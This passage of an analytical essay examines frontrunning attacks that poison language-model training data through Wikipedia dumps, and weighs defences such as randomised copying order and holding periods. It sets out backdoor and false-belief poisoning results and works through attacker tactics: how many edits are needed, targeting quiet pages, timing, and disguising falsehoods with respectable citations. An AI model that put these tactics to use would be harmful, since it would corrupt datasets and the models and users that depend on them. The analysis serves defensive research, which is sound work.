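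The way Wikipedia's volunteers find vandalism explains this shape. *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a 2025 research task on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public project tracker, distinguishes four speeds of moderation. Automatic filters block some edits before they appear. Bots revert others, often within seconds. Editors who watch a feed of recent changes, or a personal list of articles, catch more within seconds or minutes. The rest stay until someone happens to come across them, which usually takes days and occasionally years.

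The typical reversion time seems to have changed little over the years. *Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009) found a median of four minutes on English Wikipedia, close to the five minutes of 2021 and 2022. It also found that some subtle vandalism lasted for months or years.

The average reversion time is less certain. Carlini and colleagues give 2.5 hours and use this figure to calculate how well a randomised dump would protect articles, but it is hard to reconcile with their own distribution. If a tenth of reversions took more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average. The 22% that took between an hour and a day add at least another 0.2. Some reversions took weeks or months, so the true average is probably much higher than 2.5 hours, unless they excluded the slowest cases.

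The method also tends to make moderators look faster than they are. If a reversion removed vandalism from several edits back, the researchers measured the time from the most recent edit, which made the interval too short. Some quick reversions are also just editors undoing their own work. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) counted 12,666 article edits by new editors that were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers had reverted 1,375 of these (11%) themselves, usually to correct a small mistake or undo a test.

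Researchers can now identify reversions more exactly. Wikipedia tags reverted edits, but the tag does not record who reverted them or when. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* started from these tags and searched each article's history for the revision that restored an earlier version. It found one for 98.6% of 16,381 tagged edits. If both of the study's counts cover the same edits, about 77% of the reversions came within two days. Carlini and colleagues, using an older method, had found 90% within one day. The two figures are not directly comparable because the newer one covers only newcomers' edits, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if the older method underestimated reversion times.

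A more serious gap is that the distribution includes only edits that someone eventually reverted, so the finding that half disappeared within five minutes does not apply to all malicious edits. The distribution leaves out false statements that nobody noticed and those that an editor rewrote without an identifiable comment.

Errors that look like ordinary content can last for years. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes an analysis of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to scientific papers that journals had withdrawn. Editors had added just over half of them before the withdrawal, and the median time to correct one of these was 3.68 years. These citations are harder to catch than most vandalism because editors added them in good faith and spotting the problem requires news from outside Wikipedia. An attacker who could write errors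 this inconspicuous would not need frontrunning, because they could make the edit at any time and wait for the next dump. Precise timing matters for text that moderators would recognise as bad once they saw it.

### The 6.5% estimate

An edit made too late misses the dump, and one made too early gives moderators time to revert it. The attacker has to balance these risks without knowing exactly when the page will be copied.

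Carlini and colleagues modelled this with an adjustment, *a*, that shifts every edit by the same amount relative to its predicted copying time. A negative value means editing earlier than the prediction. With slightly simplified notation, the share of edits that reach the dump is at least:

**A(a) = (1/N) × Σ (1 − r) × (1 − l)**

The symbol Σ means that the calculation adds up the results for all articles, and dividing by N gives the average.

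| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | the number of articles |
| r | the probability that moderators revert the edit before the worker copies the article (edit too early) |
| l | 1 if the worker has already copied the article when the attacker edits it, otherwise 0 (edit too late) |

The researchers knew only a range of possible copying times for each article, which they had worked out from the edit histories. They chose the times least favourable to the attacker, using the earliest to decide whether an edit came too late and the latest to calculate the chance of a reversion.

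Suppose the edit histories show that a worker copied an article between 14:00 and 14:50. An edit at 13:55 is certainly in time, so l is 0. It has to survive for 55 minutes, until 14:50, and about a third of reverted edits last that long, so the article adds about 0.33 to the sum. An edit at 14:05 adds nothing, even though the worker may not have copied the article until 14:40.

Carlini and colleagues calculated A(a) for many values of *a* and took the highest result, 0.065. By this estimate, an attacker could have poisoned at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single dump.

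This is much lower than the 32% of reversions that took over an hour. Given the formula, the calculation must have either counted many edits as too late or required many of them to survive for much longer than an hour. Using the same adjustment for every article makes this worse, because moving all the edits earlier lets some that would have been too late arrive in time but gives moderators more time to find the rest.

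The treatment of copying times and the short reversion times both make 6.5% a conservative figure. However, the researchers picked the best value of *a* with hindsight, which makes the figure less conservative. They call this cheating but do not consider it a major problem, because an attacker could estimate a good value from earlier dumps.

The larger difficulty is scale, because the formula treats each edit separately and doesn't account for the thousands of others happening at the same time. Wikipedia limits how quickly people can edit and blocks the addresses of vandals, and Carlini and colleagues accept that such measures would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. The paper's peer reviewers wanted more discussion of how to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones, and of whether poisoning would remain feasible at scale.

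The figure is therefore more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the dump than as the share of Wikipedia that one person could change. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a dump would take about 3,800 edits. An attacker using the web comments that Graf and colleagues studied would need about 190,000 attempts, so Wikipedia is a far more efficient target. But 3,800 malicious edits in about a day would be conspicuous. Once moderators noticed what the edits had in common, they could remove them together and add a filter to block the rest.

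Other factors would raise an attacker's chances. The estimate assumes one attempt per article, but an attacker could restore the text each time editors remove it. It also assumes that reversion times are the same for every article, but an attacker could choose articles that few people watch. Both tactics suit someone who wants to change a few particular articles, who would also be less likely to run into the limits on mass editing.

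### Other languages

Datasets in languages other than English often depend more heavily on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedia editions. To see whether those editions were also at risk, Carlini and colleagues repeated their analysis for 35 of the 39 other languages in Wiki-40B, a common dataset for training multilingual models. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they could not obtain the dumps for the period, and Tagalog because it had too little data.

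The estimated share of articles that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The estimate was higher than the one for English in 22 of the 35 languages.

Carlini and colleagues attribute this mainly to more predictable dumps. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so the time at which an article is copied can vary less. It also changes less between dumps, so the workers' speed stays more stable. This may be why some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had results similar to English.

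Differences in moderation may also play a part. According to a separate task on Wikimedia Phabricator, nine Wikipedia communities, including the English, Spanish, French and Russian, had developed their own bots to revert bad edits automatically. Most of the 36 editions in the analysis therefore had no bot of their own and presumably relied more on human editors.

The results for individual languages are rough. None of the researchers actively contributed to any Wikipedia. For each language, they searched editors' comments for words meaning "revert" or "undo" and checked samples to see whether those words marked reversions. The resulting word lists caught only some reversions, often automated ones, so the researchers regard their reversion times as lower bounds.

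Some of the lowest estimates may also reflect a lack of data. When people edit an encyclopedia less often, its edit histories give only a wide range for each copying time. The formula assumes the worst case at both ends of that range, so a wide range produces a low estimate even if the dump is highly predictable. Carlini and colleagues give the Slovak and Slovenian editions as examples. So a low estimate for a small edition is not good evidence that it is safe.

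### What this much poison does to a model

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker who controlled a small share of the training data could change a finished chatbot. They calculated that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so an attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia would control up to 0.27% of the dataset. The experiments used a lower share, 0.1%.

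They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The models then went through chatbot training on clean data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards:

- **Gibberish:** After a trigger phrase, poisoned models produced nonsense in response to as many as 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, their output was as coherent as that of clean models.
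- **Leaking prompts:** After a trigger, the models repeated text from earlier in the conversation, which could include confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this revealed more than a handwritten request did in clean models.
- **False beliefs:** With no trigger at all, the models became more likely to favour a chosen product or give a chosen wrong answer. One told a user that Texas was slightly smaller than California.
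- **Harmful requests:** The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger did not make them measurably less safe.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison, and it still worked at 0.001% of the data.

The step from 6.5% of Wikipedia to 0.27% of the dataset overstates how much text an attacker could poison. Carlini and colleagues estimated a share of articles, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as a share of the text. The two are equal only if the affected articles end up with as much of the attacker's text as they had original text. Most edits change only part of an article, and replacing a whole article is the kind of vandalism that bots and editors notice first.

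Wikipedia also makes up a smaller part of some newer datasets. It accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the dataset. That is far below the 0.1% used in most of these experiments, though still above the lowest share at which the gibberish attack worked. The comparison is rough because one figure counts documents and the other counts tokens.

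Model developers trust Wikipedia more than most sources. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often give it extra weight in training, so a model may see a poisoned article several times. OLMo's developers also did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxic language. Malicious text in a Wikipedia dump may therefore face fewer checks than the same text in a comment on an ordinary website.

The poison in these experiments consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant. An editor would immediately recognise such a passage as out of place in an encyclopedia, so an attacker would need precise timing to get it into a dump. Later studies suggest that the conversation format is not essential. Graf and colleagues shifted models' preferences between companies with text that had no conversation labels, although the effect faded more in larger models during later training. Hu and colleagues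 found that ordinary prose usually planted a backdoor more effectively than sample conversations did. Such text could stay on a page longer before anyone objected, which would make the attack less dependent on exact timing.

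## Randomising when each page is copied

Frontrunning works on Wikipedia because the dump software copies the articles in the same order every time. In the first of two timing defences that Carlini and colleagues propose, the curator shuffles the list of articles before each dump, and the workers copy them in the shuffled order over a period of, say, 24 hours. An attacker still knows the day of the dump but can't predict when in that period a worker will copy a given article. To be sure of getting an edit into the dump, the attacker has to keep it in place for the whole period.

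### The 89.5% estimate

Let W be the length of the copying window, and suppose that every malicious edit stays up for exactly the detection time Δ. The attacker edits an article as the window opens, and a worker copies it at a moment that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. The dump includes the edit only if that moment comes within the first Δ hours, which has a probability of Δ/W. The rest of the time the article is safe:

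**share of articles protected = 1 − Δ / W**

Carlini and colleagues put the average detection time on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. With a 24-hour window, the formula gives 1 − 2.5/24, or just under 89.6%, which they report as 89.5%.

This figure was calculated without a trial on a shuffled dump. The word "protected" is also slightly misleading, because every article that an attacker edits has about a one in ten chance of entering the dump in its malicious form. The remaining 10.5% is not a fixed group of exposed articles.

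### Allowing for slow reversions

The formula uses a single detection time, although reversion times vary widely. A more careful calculation uses the whole distribution. Let S(u) be the share of bad edits still in place after a time u. An edit made as the window opens then has this inclusion probability:

**P = (1/W) × ∫₀ᵂ S(u) du**

P is the average of S over the window. The integral is the average time an edit is up during the window, so the simpler formula is correct if Δ stands for that average. The value of 2.5 hours is doubtful, though.

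The following illustration joins the four published points of the reversion curve with straight lines on a logarithmic time scale. For the first five minutes, it uses a straight line on a linear scale.

| Time since the edit | S at start and end | Average S | Average time the edit is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 minutes | 100% to 50% | 75% | 3.8 min |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 50% to 35% | 40% | 10.1 min |
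| 30 to 60 minutes | 35% to 32% | 33% | 10.0 min |
| 1 to 24 hours | 32% to 10% | 16% | 220.3 min |
| Whole window | 100% to 10% | 17% | 244.2 min |

The average edit stays up for 244 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, so it has about a 17% chance of being included, and the protection is about 83%. The effective detection time is 4.1 hours instead of 2.5.

Nine tenths of the total comes from the period between one hour and one day. The paper gives S only at the two ends of that period, so the result depends on how S falls between them. Because S can never rise, any curve through the four points gives an inclusion probability between 11% and 33%. The published estimate is therefore at the optimistic end of the range that the paper's rounded figures allow.

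The same method shows how much a longer window would help.

| Copying window | Included, formula with Δ = 2.5 hours | Included, reversion curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 40% |
| 6 hours | 42% | 27% |
| 12 hours | 21% | 22% |
| 24 hours | 10% | 17% |
| 7 days | 1.5% | 2.4% to 11% |

The last row gives a range because there is no figure beyond one day. Moderators could revert all the remaining edits just after the first day, or leave them up all week. In both cases, the simple formula overstates the benefit of a long window, because the edits that survive the first day are the ones moderators are slow to find.

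English Wikipedia already took nearly a day to copy in 2022, so the defence would mostly mean changing the order in which its pages are copied. Smaller language editions take less time, and shuffling a dump that finishes in an hour would still let in about 40% of edits, even if their moderators were as fast as the English ones. This is why Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the copying time as well as shuffling.

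Even a 24-hour window is too short for some pages. If bad edits to a little-read article usually last 12 hours, the dump includes half of them.

### Comparing the result with the original attack

The defence leaves 10.5% of articles unprotected, compared with an estimated 6.5% that an attacker could poison on undefended Wikipedia. This doesn't necessarily mean that the defence makes things worse, because the 6.5% is a deliberate lower bound, while the 10.5% is an average from a simple model in which the attacker makes every edit at the best possible moment.

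A fairer comparison applies the same reversion curve to both situations. When the order is predictable, an attacker who edits an article an hour before a worker copies it succeeds about 32% of the time. With a random order and a 24-hour window, the success rate is about 17%. Shuffling therefore roughly halves this attacker's success rate, and has a larger effect against one who can predict the copying time to within a few minutes.

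Whether that is enough depends on how many poisoned articles the attacker needs. At these rates, getting 250 into the dump would take about 780 edits if the order is predictable and about 1,500 if it is random, which is nearly twice as many but still feasible.

Randomising the order may help more by forcing the edits closer together. Under the old system, an attacker could follow the workers' progress through the queue and spread the edits over most of a day. With a shuffled order, every edit has its best chance of being copied when the window opens. An edit made halfway through has only an 11% chance, partly because a worker may already have copied the article. An attacker must either make 1,500 edits in a short burst, which moderators would probably notice, or spread them out and make more.

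### Repeated edits and multiple accounts

All these figures assume one edit per article. Carlini and colleagues state that their estimate also assumes the attacker cannot use Sybil accounts (fake accounts run by one person) to restore the malicious text automatically after moderators remove it. They accept that the protection is weaker if the attacker can.

If the attacker restores the text once, immediately after the first reversion, and the second edit lasts as long on average as the first, the reversion curve suggests that the inclusion probability rises from 17% to about 31%. That is close to the success rate of a single edit made an hour before a predictable copy. If the attacker keeps restoring the text all day, it is almost always there when a worker copies the page, so randomising the order gives little protection.

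In practice, a second edit would probably not last as long. Moderators who have just removed a passage may be watching the page, and they can block the account or lock the article. Using multiple accounts helps an attacker get around blocks, but it doesn't help if the article is locked. Randomisation therefore means that attackers can't rely on one quiet, well-timed edit and must instead keep up a public dispute that may last for hours. This is much worse for them, even if some succeed.

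Blockchains, which are shared ledgers that record transactions in batches called blocks, offer a parallel. Frontrunning on a blockchain means getting a transaction placed ahead of someone else's to profit from it. Some designs randomise the order within each block. *Time Is Money* (2026) explains that an attacker can respond by submitting many copies of a transaction, so that one probably lands ahead of the target. The copies burden the system, and frontrunning continues. *Quick Order Fairness* (2023) describes the same weakness and notes that the extra transactions can be cheap.

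On Wikipedia, the equivalent is to repeat an edit on one page or make similar edits on many pages. An attacker who does not care which articles contain the poisoned text can edit many pages once each.

*Time Is Money* also proposes a remedy for blockchains, a lottery in which a transaction's chance of going first depends on its bid raised to a power greater than one. Splitting a bid then reduces the total chance. If the power is two, ten bids, each a tenth of the original, together have a tenth of its weight. Wikipedia edits are free, so a curator would have to rely on limits and blocks to make extra attempts harder.

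### Keeping the order secret

Shuffling the order gives no protection if the attacker can find out the new order. The same difficulty arises in remote attestation, a way of checking small networked devices for malware. A trusted part of the device computes a fingerprint of the memory, one block at a time. If it pauses between blocks to let other programs run, malware can move from an unchecked block to a checked one.

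*SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) builds on an earlier scheme, SMARM, that checks the blocks in a secret random order. Malware that can detect only how many blocks remain has the best chance of escaping if it moves to a new place after each step. With n blocks, each step has roughly a 1/n chance of catching it, so it escapes the whole check with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when n is large. Seven complete checks reduce this to less than 0.1%. These figures come from a mathematical analysis of SMARM. The experiments in *SMARM+* measured running time, storage and energy use.

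Repetition would help Wikipedia much less. Each check of a device is another chance to catch malware, but copying an article again does not remove an edit that nobody has noticed. If the dump software copied every article at two independent random times and kept only text that appeared in both copies, the inclusion probability for a single edit would fall from 17% to about 13%, based on the reversion curve. More copies could not bring it below 10%, because a tenth of the edits outlast the whole day.

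The requirement that the order be private and new each time does carry over. SMARM generates the order from a secret key and a number used only once. If a curator shuffled the articles once and then reused the list, an attacker could gradually work out the copying times from the edit histories in earlier dumps, much as Carlini and colleagues did for the original order.

Partial leaks matter too. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of the field, distinguishes three levels of knowledge malware might have: how much memory remains unchecked, which blocks the device has already checked, and which it will check next. Knowing the future order helps the malware most. For a Wikipedia dump, the first level would be an overall progress figure, which is nearly harmless because it does not identify any articles.

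A list of the finished articles would be more useful to an attacker, who could wait until the last hour of a 24-hour window, when about 4% of articles remained, and edit only those. Each edit would have about a 40% chance of inclusion. The attacker could not count on any particular article being among them, but one who only wanted 250 poisoned articles would have plenty to choose from. A curator should therefore not release finished files, or statistics that reveal which articles are finished, until the whole dump is complete.

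Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that the curator shuffled the list. *Quick Order Fairness* describes a blockchain protocol that partly addresses this problem by having the participants who generate the random order commit to their contributions beforehand. A dataset curator could similarly publish a cryptographic hash of the random seed before the dump and the seed itself afterwards. Anyone could then reconstruct the order and compare it with the edits that the dump included.

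### Evidence from surprise inspections

Research on inspections gives some evidence of how people respond to predictable schedules. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) studied US nursing homes, where inspectors arrive unannounced but at fairly regular intervals. The homes reduced their effort after an inspection, when another was unlikely, and increased it as the next approached. Patient survival followed the same pattern.

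*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* then used a model to estimate that unpredictable timing would increase effort as much as carrying out 10% more inspections, with little loss of information about quality. The estimate was 12% in an earlier version, which Gandhi and colleagues released in 2025.

The observed behaviour supports the defence's premise that people with something to gain will adapt to a schedule even when nobody announces it. The estimated benefit doesn't transfer to datasets, because a nursing home has to provide care every day and has limited room to change its staffing, while a frontrunning attacker needs to alter a page for only a few minutes and depends almost entirely on choosing the right minutes.

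Random timing is not always better for an inspector. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle analyse an employer who checks whether someone is working on a long project. They find that random inspections are best when the work mainly prevents breakdowns, and predictable ones are best when it mainly produces breakthroughs. Keeping malicious text out of a dataset looks more like preventing a breakdown. However, their model is about motivating an employee, and a curator does not employ the attacker.

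### Articles from different times

A shuffled dump has no single date because its articles are copied at different times. If an editor moves a paragraph from one article to another during the copying, the dump may contain it twice or not at all. The old dumps had this fault too, since copying took nearly a day. Shuffling within the same day would not widen the range of copying times, but extending the window to a week would. A curator could record when the software copied each article and publish those times with the finished dump. This would not help an attacker predict the next dump's copying times as long as that dump used a new order.

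Randomising the order of visits also leaves crawlers that revisit pages continuously with more outdated copies. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina compared different orders by the average share of stored copies that still matched the live pages. When pages change about as often as the crawler visits them, their formulas give 63% for a fixed order, 60% for an order reshuffled each round, and 50% for choosing a page at random for every visit. Shuffling does worse than a fixed order because the crawler may visit a page at the end of one round and again at the start of the next, then leave it for almost two rounds. The loss would be smaller for Wikipedia, since a one-day shuffle changes little when dumps are weeks apart.

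Another possibility is to save every article as it stood at one secret, randomly chosen moment. All the articles would have the same date, and a single edit made as the window opened would have the same 17% chance of inclusion. But the edits would no longer succeed or fail separately, so the result could be far from the average, whereas a shuffled order gives a result close to it every time. If the chosen moment came within five minutes of a large batch of edits, at least half of them would be included, but a moment 20 hours later would catch only about 11%.

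This choice may matter more now than it did in 2022. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records that Wikimedia has released a new file export system and deprecated the old dumps. If the new exports take every article from the same moment, shuffling the articles would have no effect, and the curator would have to randomise the cut-off time instead.

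## Holding content back until it has been reviewed

A holding period works whether the curator copies articles one at a time or all at the same moment, and the curator does not have to keep the schedule secret. It is the second timing defence that Carlini and colleagues propose for Wikipedia, and they consider it more comprehensive than a random order. Some malicious text still gets copied, but the curator removes it before anyone receives the dataset:

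1. At time t, the curator copies the article and freezes the copy. The live page stays open, so people can go on editing it.
2. The curator waits for a holding period T, which should be longer than the detection time Δ.
3. The curator goes through the edits that people made to the live page during the wait, picks out the reversions and corrections by trusted moderators, and applies them to the frozen copy.
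4. At time t + T, the curator releases the corrected copy.

Suppose an attacker edits an article at 13:50, the curator copies it at 14:00, and a moderator reverts the edit at 14:10. An ordinary dump would contain the malicious text permanently. With a one-day holding period, the curator applies the 14:10 reversion and releases a clean article the next afternoon. To reach the released dataset, an edit must survive for d + T instead of d, where d is the time between the edit and the copy and T is the holding period. Even a well-timed edit must therefore survive for about a day.

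The holding period T has to run from the moment the curator copies each page. The old dumps of English Wikipedia took nearly a day to copy. If a curator released such a dump one day after copying began, the first pages would get a full day of review and the last pages almost none, so an attacker would choose articles near the end of the queue.

### Whose edits to apply

If the curator accepted every edit from the waiting period, an attacker could make the malicious edit just before the release at t + T, and the delay would achieve nothing. Another reason to accept only trusted moderators' edits, according to Carlini and colleagues, is that attackers could otherwise selectively delete or revert passages. For example, an attacker could remove the one sentence in an article that contradicts a false claim elsewhere.

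This restriction gives the holding period an advantage over shuffling. When a dump is shuffled, an attacker can keep restoring the malicious text until a worker copies the page. With a holding period, the curator ignores untrusted edits made after the copy is frozen at t, so one reversion by a trusted moderator is enough to remove the malicious text from the copy, even if the attacker restores it on the page.

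Applying some edits and ignoring others can be awkward. Suppose a newcomer adds a paragraph at 15:00 and a moderator deletes the malicious sentence at 16:00. The live page now has both changes, but the newcomer's paragraph could be the attacker's second attempt. The curator needs the deletion without the paragraph, and software can't always separate the two if they affect the same lines. When a moderator restores an exact version from before t, the curator can just use that version. Most reversions seem to be of this kind. The study of Wikipedia's mentorship programme found a restored version for nearly all the reverted edits it examined.

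The curator also has to decide which editors to trust. A short list of administrators would leave out many sound reversions by ordinary editors, but a longer list would be easier for a patient attacker to join by making harmless edits for a few months.

### The fivefold estimate

Carlini and colleagues estimate the benefit from reversion times on English Wikipedia, where half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day. Extending the review time from five minutes to one day would therefore cut the share of bad edits that survive from 50% to 10%.

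An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor, has to make about 250 / 0.5 = 500 edits with five minutes of review and 250 / 0.1 = 2,500 with a day. The 500 figure assumes that the attacker can time every edit to within five minutes of the copying. An attacker who is off by an hour already needs about 780 edits, so a day of review roughly triples that attacker's work. On the same reversion curve, shuffling the articles over 24 hours would require the attacker to make about 1,500 edits.

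The delay does not limit the size of an attack, since someone with enough accounts can make 2,500 edits, or 25,000. But a larger attack is easier to notice, and the holding period gives moderators time to respond. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (2008) describes how Wikipedia editors who find one false claim can look for other changes by the same user. If moderators had reverted 2,250 edits from a group of accounts, they would have good reason to check those accounts' other 250, and any they removed before t + T would stay out of the dataset. The fivefold estimate leaves out this benefit because it treats each edit separately.

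In other ways, the estimate is too favourable to the defence. It counts reversions by anyone, while the curator would apply only those by trusted moderators. It also leaves out edits that nobody reverted.

### Edits that nobody reverts

Let u be the share of malicious edits that nobody ever reverts, and let S(T) be the share of the rest that last longer than T. The share that gets through a holding period of length T is then u + (1 − u) × S(T). The following table uses published values of S(T), 50% for five minutes and 10% for a day, with illustrative values of u.

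| Never reverted (u) | Left after 5 minutes | Left after 1 day | Edits needed for 250 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 500, rising to 2,500 |
| 10% | 55% | 19% | 450, rising to 1,300 |
| 30% | 65% | 37% | 380, rising to 680 |
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 330, rising to 450 |

If moderators miss only one malicious edit in ten, the fivefold gain falls to less than threefold. If they miss half, a day's delay increases the attacker's work by little more than a third.

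How much editors miss depends on what the attacker writes. In a small study in 2008, P. D. Magnus added minor falsehoods to Wikipedia's biographies of well-known and less well-known philosophers. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours and marked some others as needing a citation. The median response time was 2 hours and 15 minutes, presumably counting only the falsehoods that editors dealt with. Magnus repeated the study in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and found "surprisingly similar results", but acknowledged that the original methods were crude.

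These falsehoods resemble a careful attacker's edits more closely than ordinary vandalism does. A two-day holding period would have let through at least half of them, or somewhat fewer if the curator also dropped sentences that editors had marked. At that rate, an attacker would need 375 to 500 edits for 250 to survive, far below the 2,500 that the reversion curve suggests. The study was small and covered a single subject, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern, which is that editors either corrected a falsehood within hours or left it for at least two days.

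Invented articles follow a similar pattern, although editors catch more of them. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Volunteers check, or "patrol", most new articles within an hour of creation, and the study measured how long after this check each hoax was flagged. The last column below applies the results to an attacker who needs 250 surviving articles.

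| Time since patrol | Hoaxes not yet flagged | Articles needed for 250 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 2,500 |
| 1 day | 8% | 3,100 |
| 1 week | 6% | 4,200 |
| 1 month | 4% | 6,300 |
| 1 year | 1% | 25,000 |

Most of the benefit of holding content back comes from the first hour. Extending the holding period from a day to a month would only halve the number of surviving hoaxes. Of the hoaxes still unflagged after a day, half go unflagged for at least another month, and 18% for at least another year.

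A curator would also need to act on the flag without waiting for the deletion. Editors discuss a flagged article before deleting it, and 12% of the deletions came more than a day after the flag. A frozen copy that dropped only deleted articles would include some hoaxes that editors had already identified.

These figures still leave out hoaxes that nobody has found. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise hoaxes, ran it on Wikipedia's full history and found some that editors had missed. They also showed people pairs of articles, one real and one invented, and asked them to pick out the hoax without searching the web. People were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Good formatting misled them, and *Hoaxpedia* (2024) describes hoax articles as generally well written and in line with Wikipedia's guidelines, which also suggests that style is a poor guide. An editor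 with time to check sources should do better than the people in the test, but a quick patrol may not involve much checking.

False statements inside genuine articles are harder to study because Wikipedia has no label for them, so Kumar and colleagues left them out. The closest evidence is how long editors took to correct citations to retracted papers. The median was 3.68 years, longer than any practical holding period. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that corrections came sooner when a bot had flagged the citation, and later when the retracted paper was highly cited. It suggests that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. An attacker could exploit this hesitation by citing a respectable source for a false claim.

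### Quiet pages and small editions

The evidence that Δ is longer on quiet articles is modest. In Magnus's first study, corrections took about twice as long on the less prominent biographies. Kumar and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.23) between a hoax's daily views and its survival time. Even so, 24 hoaxes each received more than 10,000 views before an editor flagged them.

Curators cannot tell from the available figures how long to hold back content from small language editions. The reversion times that Carlini and colleagues calculated for other languages are lower bounds, so a holding period that matched them could be too short. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, note that large communities such as English Wikipedia can build and test advanced tools against vandalism, while smaller ones may lack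 the volunteers to do so.

The curator could set a longer T for these editions and for rarely edited pages. That would help if moderators were slow but reliable, but if nobody checks a page, a month without a reversion provides hardly more assurance than a day.

### Choosing a version that has lasted

A curator can look through an article's edit history and take the last revision that stayed in place for a set time, such as 24 hours. Unlike freezing a copy and waiting, this requires no delay after copying, and it also works on old edit histories.

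The curator has to make an exception to the rule and skip any revision that a trusted moderator has reverted, however long it lasted. Suppose an attacker edits a page at 10:00 on Monday, a moderator reverts the edit at 12:00 on Tuesday, and the curator selects a revision at 14:00 that day. The malicious revision lasted 26 hours, while the repaired one has been up for only two. Without the exception, a 24-hour rule would choose the malicious revision even though the live page is clean.

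Busy articles cause a different problem. If people edit a page every few hours, it may have no recent revision that stayed current for a whole day, so the rule selects one from an earlier quiet period, possibly months ago. An attacker could keep the dataset's copy of an article outdated by repeatedly making trivial edits that restart the clock. The curator could instead check whether each change survived for 24 hours, even if other people edited the page in the meantime, but this would require software that tracks individual passages across revisions.

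With the exception for rejected revisions in place, the protection would be about the same as that of a holding period of equal length, judging by the reversion curve. About 10% of the bad edits that moderators eventually revert would last a day and qualify. Unnoticed edits would also qualify, and quiet pages would again be the easiest targets.

### Choosing a version that someone has approved

A curator can take the last revision that a trusted person has explicitly accepted, rather than assume an edit is approved because nobody has objected. Some Wikipedia editions already record this through a system called Flagged Revisions, which divides users into trusted and untrusted groups. When an untrusted user changes an article, readers still see the last approved revision by default until a reviewer accepts or reverts the change. Account holders become trusted automatically once they meet their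 edition's thresholds, while people without accounts remain untrusted.

Tran, Champion and colleagues compared activity before and after 17 editions introduced the system, and found it very effective at keeping low-quality edits out of public view. Editors had feared that it would drive contributors away. The study found some evidence of this among people without accounts, but the overall effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most.

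For a dataset, this is the strongest evidence for any of the variants, since it comes from a system in real use. It shows that reviewers can stop obvious damage before publication. However, they mainly look for vandalism and sloppy mistakes, and may approve an edit without checking every fact. A plausible falsehood could pass, and an attacker could avoid review by editing until an account becomes trusted.

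Few editions provide these approvals. German Wikipedia introduced the system in 2008 and, after a year's trial, voted 905 to 362 to keep it. The system eventually reached 25 of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions, according to *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024). Many editors continued to worry about its effect on their communities, and in 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation indefinitely stopped introducing it on new sites. English Wikipedia uses a scaled-back form, Pending Changes, only on selected articles, so a curator could not use it to choose a version of every English page.

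Most of the objections concerned the delay before a contributor's work appears. A curator could include only approved revisions in a dataset without changing the live site, so newcomers would still see their edits immediately. Someone would still have to review the revisions, however, and a backlog would leave the dataset with old versions of the affected articles.

### Scoring recent edits

Scoring edits automatically could reduce the amount of reviewing. Wikimedia's ORES service uses machine learning to estimate the probability that an edit is damaging. A curator could accept low-scoring edits after a short wait and hold back high-scoring ones until a moderator had looked at them. If nobody reviewed an edit in time, the curator could use the previous revision.

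Kumar and colleagues' hoax classifier gives some idea of what such screening can do. It was right 91% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of real and invented articles. In the comparison with human readers, it scored 86% and the readers scored 66%. It used information that readers did not see on the page, such as the author's previous edits and how often other articles had mentioned the subject.

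Hoaxes are much rarer in practice than in the test set. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 new articles are hoaxes and the classifier correctly classifies 91% of each kind. It would flag 91 hoaxes along with 891 real articles. An encyclopedia could not delete all the flagged articles, but a dataset curator could leave them out or hold them for another month with little harm to the dataset. This makes imperfect scores more useful for filtering datasets than for moderating the live site.

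However, if the scoring model is public, an attacker can test different wordings and submit one that scores well. A classifier trained on past reversions may also be weakest on subtle falsehoods, because moderators rarely reverted them and so left it few examples. In that case, scores would mostly speed up the removal of edits that moderators would have reverted during a one-day wait anyway.

### How long to wait

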